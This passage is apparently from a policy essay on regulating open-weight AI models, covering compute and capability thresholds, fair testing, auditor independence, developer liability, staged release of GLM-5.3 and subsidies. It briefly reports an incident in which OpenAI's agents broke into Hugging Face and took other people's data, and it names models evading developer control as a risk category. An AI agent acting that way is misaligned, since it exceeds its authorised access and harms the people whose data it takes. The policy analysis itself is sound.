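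The Act exempts open-weight developers from some duties, but only for models below the line. The exemption also requires a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. GLM-5.2's MIT licence does, but Kimi K3's probably does not, because it requires large resellers to sign a separate agreement. Even exempt developers have to respect copyright rules and publish a summary of their training data. Above the line, according to Tse and colleagues, the EU's code of practice expects open-weight developers to take steps that include evaluating the model, attacking it to find weaknesses, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from theft. The exemption therefore mostly helps developers of smaller models, where it does the least harm.

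Compute thresholds can miss dangerous models, however. Some of the largest increases in hacking ability in 2026 came from further training of existing models, which takes much less computing than the original training. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro this way, and Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws. A developer could also build a capable model with little compute by distilling a stronger one. The BSA wants a law to apply only when a model passes a high compute threshold and an evaluation also finds serious national security risks, which would exempt a dangerous model trained with less compute. Applying the law when either condition is met would cover such models, but someone would then have to run at least a quick capability test on models below the threshold.

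Tse and colleagues want capability thresholds to be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones. They weigh where people will use the model, who might misuse it, the worst it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. Releasing a model's weights expands the range of places it is used and people who might misuse it, even if its abilities stay the same. A model that finds software flaws might therefore be acceptable behind a monitored service but not as a download. The threshold can also rise over time, because releasing the same model becomes safer if software makers repair the flaws it can find.

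Their scheme also sorts releases by comparing them with the best closed models. An open-weight model that surpassed those would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that matched them would get standard tests, and one well below them would get only light checks. This part is less convincing, because the frontier moves so fast that a model can be well behind it and still be more dangerous than any model people could download a few months earlier. The best earlier open-weight model is therefore the more useful comparison.

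### What a test can establish

Giving open and closed models the same test can be unfair because a closed model comes with protections that a downloaded one lacks. If testers examine each product as a customer would receive it, they will credit the closed model's filters but also the open model's refusals, which anyone can remove, so the open model would look safer than it is. If testers strip the protections from both, they learn how capable each model is but ignore protections that would operate on the closed one in actual use. A fair procedure would measure both models' full ability and then give credit only for safeguards that will still work after release.

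Under such a procedure, an open-weight model would fail more often than a closed model of equal ability. Masnick complains that Anthropic opposes a ban on open weights while wanting to ban everything that makes them good. The complaint is partly fair, because a company that sells closed models would gain from the difference in results. But the difference would come from a real feature of open release, and testers would be wrong to hide it just to treat open and closed models equally.

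Testers also have to decide whose misuse to simulate. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with ready-made tricks, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams, and groups with resources like those of the original developer. An open release reaches all of them at once, and the most skilled can pass an altered copy to the least skilled. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that developers specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing. Otherwise a developer could test its model with biology students for a week, find little danger, and present the result as if it also covered a funded team with a year to work.

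Even a good test can miss a danger. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canadian legislators in February that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, despite extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

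Testing mistakes add up when releases are permanent. Suppose tests catch a dangerous model 80% of the time and developers submit five dangerous models in a year. If the results are independent, the tests have a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of catching all five, so at least one will probably get through.

The rule for inconclusive tests therefore matters a great deal. If a developer has to prove that its model is safe, it may never be able to publish a strong one. If the government has to prove that a model is dangerous, most models will be released. The MONITOR Act leans towards the stricter rule because it requires approval before release. Anthropic's draft leans the other way. According to Bot Mutiny, it would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk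 would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

The word "imminent" suits open weights poorly because someone may need months after a release to strip the safeguards, learn to use the model and prepare an attack. On the day of publication, the developer could truthfully say that no attack was imminent. By the time one was, the government could no longer block the release. A law that covered open weights would need to consider how much harm a release could do over its lifetime, which is harder to estimate but more relevant to deciding whether to allow it.

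### Who should decide

The developer knows its model best and also has the most to gain from publishing it. Özcan and colleagues found large differences between companies' safety practices. Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. Özcan and colleagues want government safety institutes to set common thresholds, with specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons helping to design the tests. They suggest that this could follow the example of the scientific board that advises the body overseeing the chemical weapons treaty.

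The bills differ on who should do the testing. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would use independent organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Government staff don't rely on developers for income, but there may be too few of them, and skilled testers can earn far more at the companies they would be testing. Private auditors are easier to find but depend on the industry for work. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have dealt with this dependence partly by having CAISI certify auditors. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would only have to register. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk.

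Even when an evaluator's pay doesn't depend on the result, the hope of another contract can influence the evaluator. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and organisations including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders to ask for mandatory, independent audits and for binding standards set by the government rather than the companies.

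Anthropic's draft met strong opposition from people who usually support safety rules. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to revise the draft in response. Anthropic has a clear interest in the high threshold, which would also apply to its own models. For open-weight developers, the draft is among the mildest proposals, which does not fit the theory that Anthropic wants to regulate them out of existence.

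The BSA wants one national law to replace state laws, so that companies do not face a patchwork of rules, but none of the three bills in Congress would override stronger state laws. The strictest state's law could matter a great deal for a published model, because a developer cannot keep a file out of a state such as California once it is on the internet.

These requirements may come too late for the next few releases. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Open-weight models were recently about five months behind closed ones at hacking. If that gap holds, then even if Congress passes the act tomorrow, people will be able to download models that match today's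 best closed ones at hacking about 13 months before most of the act takes effect. The White House is moving faster on audits. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### Conduct or release?

BSA's central principle is "Tie responsibility to conduct, not release." It argues that responsibility should depend on how an organisation deploys and governs a system, not on how it obtained the model. Under this principle, a bank that lets an agent act on customers' accounts should be responsible for the results whether it downloaded the model or rented it.

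Holding operators liable for harm is sensible for lawful businesses. They know how they use the model, victims can find them, and the threat of a lawsuit gives them a reason to be careful. It fails when the operator is a criminal in another country whom nobody can identify. Laws against that person's conduct already exist, and they do not help much.

The BSA's own July letter supports a different division of duties. In it, the BSA says that each company should have the responsibilities it is in a position to fulfil, and that developers have insight into a model's design and training. Only the developer can filter the training data or test a model's worst-case abilities before anyone else has the model. By the BSA's reasoning, the developer should do this work and the company that deploys the model should answer for its use. The BSA also accepts targeted rules for models that could give expert-level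 help with weapons of mass destruction or advanced cyberattacks. Its detailed position is therefore less hostile to pre-release duties than the slogan suggests.

BSA's position on reporting is harder to defend after the summer's events. In its letter, it asks Congress to keep any duty to report incidents narrow, and gives the theft or unauthorised modification of weights as an example of what to report. A rule limited to such cases would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents took other people's data but nobody stole the model. OpenAI is a BSA member, although the letter came out eleven days before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

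The BSA also makes requests that would help users directly. It wants the government to explain how companies can check where a model came from and whether their file is the one its developer published, so they can avoid copies that have been tampered with. It also wants public money for shared testing tools and datasets, and it wants federal agencies to choose systems for their performance, security and fitness for purpose, without excluding open models. The last request suits the BSA's members, who sell software to the government and build it with both open and closed models, but it is also a fair rule for spending public money.

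### Would licensing and liability end open release?

Opponents of these bills can point to an argument that open-source developers made in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures for the most expensive models. Reason warned that the bill would hold developers liable for harmful changes other people made to their models, and that developers would keep their models closed rather than take that risk. An analysis from the California State Assembly replied that the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, created no licensing system, and did not require developers to be able to shut down copies outside their control. The governor vetoed the bill that September, so its effect on open models was never tested.

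The objection combines licensing, which delays a release and may prevent it, with liability, which lets the release go ahead but makes the developer pay if something goes wrong.

Licensing would still allow open release if a regulator approved the model, but the regulator might be too cautious. Officials would be blamed for approving a model that later caused a disaster, while few people would notice a useful model that never appeared. Delay would also do harm. Ergo was 175 days behind the best closed models when Amazon published it. A 90-day wait for approval that applied only to open-weight models would have put it 265 days behind. If closed models had to wait equally long, the gap would have stayed the same, which is a good reason to apply one timetable to both. In either case, American open-weight models would fall further behind Chinese ones, because Moonshot could publish in China without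 waiting. Fixed deadlines for the regulator would limit this harm.

Liability for altered copies is the more serious threat. A rough way to estimate what it would cost a developer is

*expected cost per year = chance of a serious incident × damages × share the developer has to pay*

If an open model had a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damages (both figures are invented), a developer liable for all of it would face an expected cost of $20 million a year. If a court held the developer liable for a tenth, the expected cost would be $2 million. Amazon could afford either amount, but a research institute such as Ai2 might not be able to insure itself even for the smaller one. A provider of closed models can charge every customer a little more to cover the risk and can reduce the risk after launch. The developer of an open model has no income from the copies to pay for insurance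 and can't reduce the risk after release, and its liability would last as long as people kept the file.

Critics are probably right that if developers had to pay for all harm from any altered copy, however careful they had been, most small ones would stop publishing capable models and large ones would hesitate. A narrower rule could make developers liable only if they skipped required tests, hid the results or published in spite of them. Developers would then know on the day of release what they had to do to avoid liability, and a stranger's later actions would not change that.

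The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This covers a case like the Hugging Face break-in, but it fits a criminal's deliberate attack with a downloaded model much less well, since the criminal intends the result. Liability is difficult to assign when an honest company fine-tunes a copy of a model and an agent running on that copy breaks into someone else's system. Unless the final text settles whether the copy still counts as the original developer's model, open-weight developers will have to assume that they are liable. The sponsors are still asking for comments, and they promise civil penalties alongside "strong government oversight and due process" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

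According to Tse and colleagues, the EU's code of practice treats a company that significantly changes a model's abilities or risks as the provider of the new version, with a provider's duties. This protects the original developer from responsibility for some of what others do, but it gives little help to someone harmed by an anonymous hobbyist who has removed a model's refusals. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who should be responsible in that case. A compensation fund that all developers of capable models paid into might serve victims better than a lawsuit against the original developer, although careful developers would be paying for careless ones.

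### Release in stages

Özcan and colleagues want most models to stay freely available, with restrictions only for the few that exceed agreed limits but would still be valuable to science. For those, they suggest letting vetted researchers download the weights, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. Other researchers could run experiments on the model in a sandbox without downloading the weights.

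Restricted downloads are fragile because a single leak has the same effect as publication. If 1,000 researchers have the weights and each has a one in a thousand chance of losing them in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 63%. In 2023, Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. Sandboxes avoid this problem, but they don't suit every kind of research, and someone has to pay for the servers. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open access, which would leave most of the world without them.

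Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A green model is acceptable even with its safeguards removed, and its developer can publish it. The developer of a yellow model should restrict or stage its release. A red model has crossed a limit for a particular danger, such as hacking or biological weapons, and its developer should suspend the release. They take these limits from an earlier framework by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. If a published model later turns out to be red, the only remedy they offer is help from hosts and others in the wider ecosystem.

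#### What Zhipu's two weeks achieved

One framework presents the staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. Zhipu announced the model on 14 August 2026 and, citing its potential for misuse, first let vetted security partners evaluate it under controlled conditions. It then widened access through its own service, and published the weights about two weeks after the announcement, once it had finished its safety evaluations and other preparations. Zhipu staff helped to write the framework, so its approval is not independent.

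The delay helped defenders somewhat, because Zhipu's partners could look for flaws before criminals had the model. But it was far shorter than the 90 days that some open-source projects allow for a fix, so it mainly helped companies that can update their products quickly.

It helped outside evaluation less. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out on 17 September, 34 days after the announcement and roughly three weeks after the weights. Anthropic's tests of the model's safeguards also came too late to influence the release. Government testers can work faster when they have early access. They examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights in July.

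A waiting period can prevent a dangerous release only if some result would lead the developer to cancel it. Tse and colleagues mention no such result in their account of GLM-5.3. Under their scheme, the model was presumably yellow in mid-August, and it was no safer after the partners had finished. Zhipu in effect treated it as a green model with a two-week delay. The delay cost the company little, since customers who wanted GLM-5.3 in the meantime had to buy it from Zhipu.

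A better version would tie publication to events instead of a date. The developer could promise to wait until outside testers had reported and maintainers had fixed an agreed share of the serious flaws its partners had found. The developer would also have to say beforehand which test results would keep the weights private. No company will find this attractive while its competitors can publish whenever they like, which is the main argument for making such conditions compulsory.

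### Paying for safer open models

Governments can also influence what developers publish by paying for it. Hedlin wants the United States to use an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet if it meets stated criteria. Governments have used such commitments to encourage vaccine makers. Here the criteria would cover performance and safety. Any American developer of an open-weight model could try to meet them, and the government would pay only on delivery. Hedlin thinks the fund would need tens of billions of dollars, because some developers struggle to raise money for a product they give away.

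He also suggests that federal agencies could prefer secure American open-weight models to closed ones when they need to customise and host their own, building on an Energy Department initiative. And he suggests that the companies with the best closed models could sell American open-weight developers the right to train on their outputs. This would let those companies earn money from distillation, which they now complain about, although Anthropic and OpenAI might not want to strengthen their cheapest competitors, whatever price they could charge.

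Hedlin argues that the United States is well placed to develop safeguards that are hard to remove, because it leads in safety research and has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity. It could share the methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also thinks a country with its own frontier open-weight models would be more credible in negotiations over common rules, because it would be offering to limit itself too.

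The negotiating argument is the strongest of these. The safety argument is weaker because a criminal can choose the least protected model that is good enough. A safer American model would protect honest users from accidents and might give Chinese developers methods to copy, but it would not reduce deliberate misuse while less protected models of similar ability remained available. If the subsidy produced an open-weight model better than any Chinese one and its safeguards failed, the subsidy would increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

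Congress has been considering a more modest form of promotion, a bill that would encourage people to adopt American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Warnings about specific, tested weaknesses would help buyers, but a campaign that treated every Chinese model as risky and every American one as safe would give them little information and conflict with the BSA's request for neutrality. Hedlin's plan at least ties payment to safety. Its value would depend on whether the government was willing to refuse payment for an excellent American model that failed the safety criteria.
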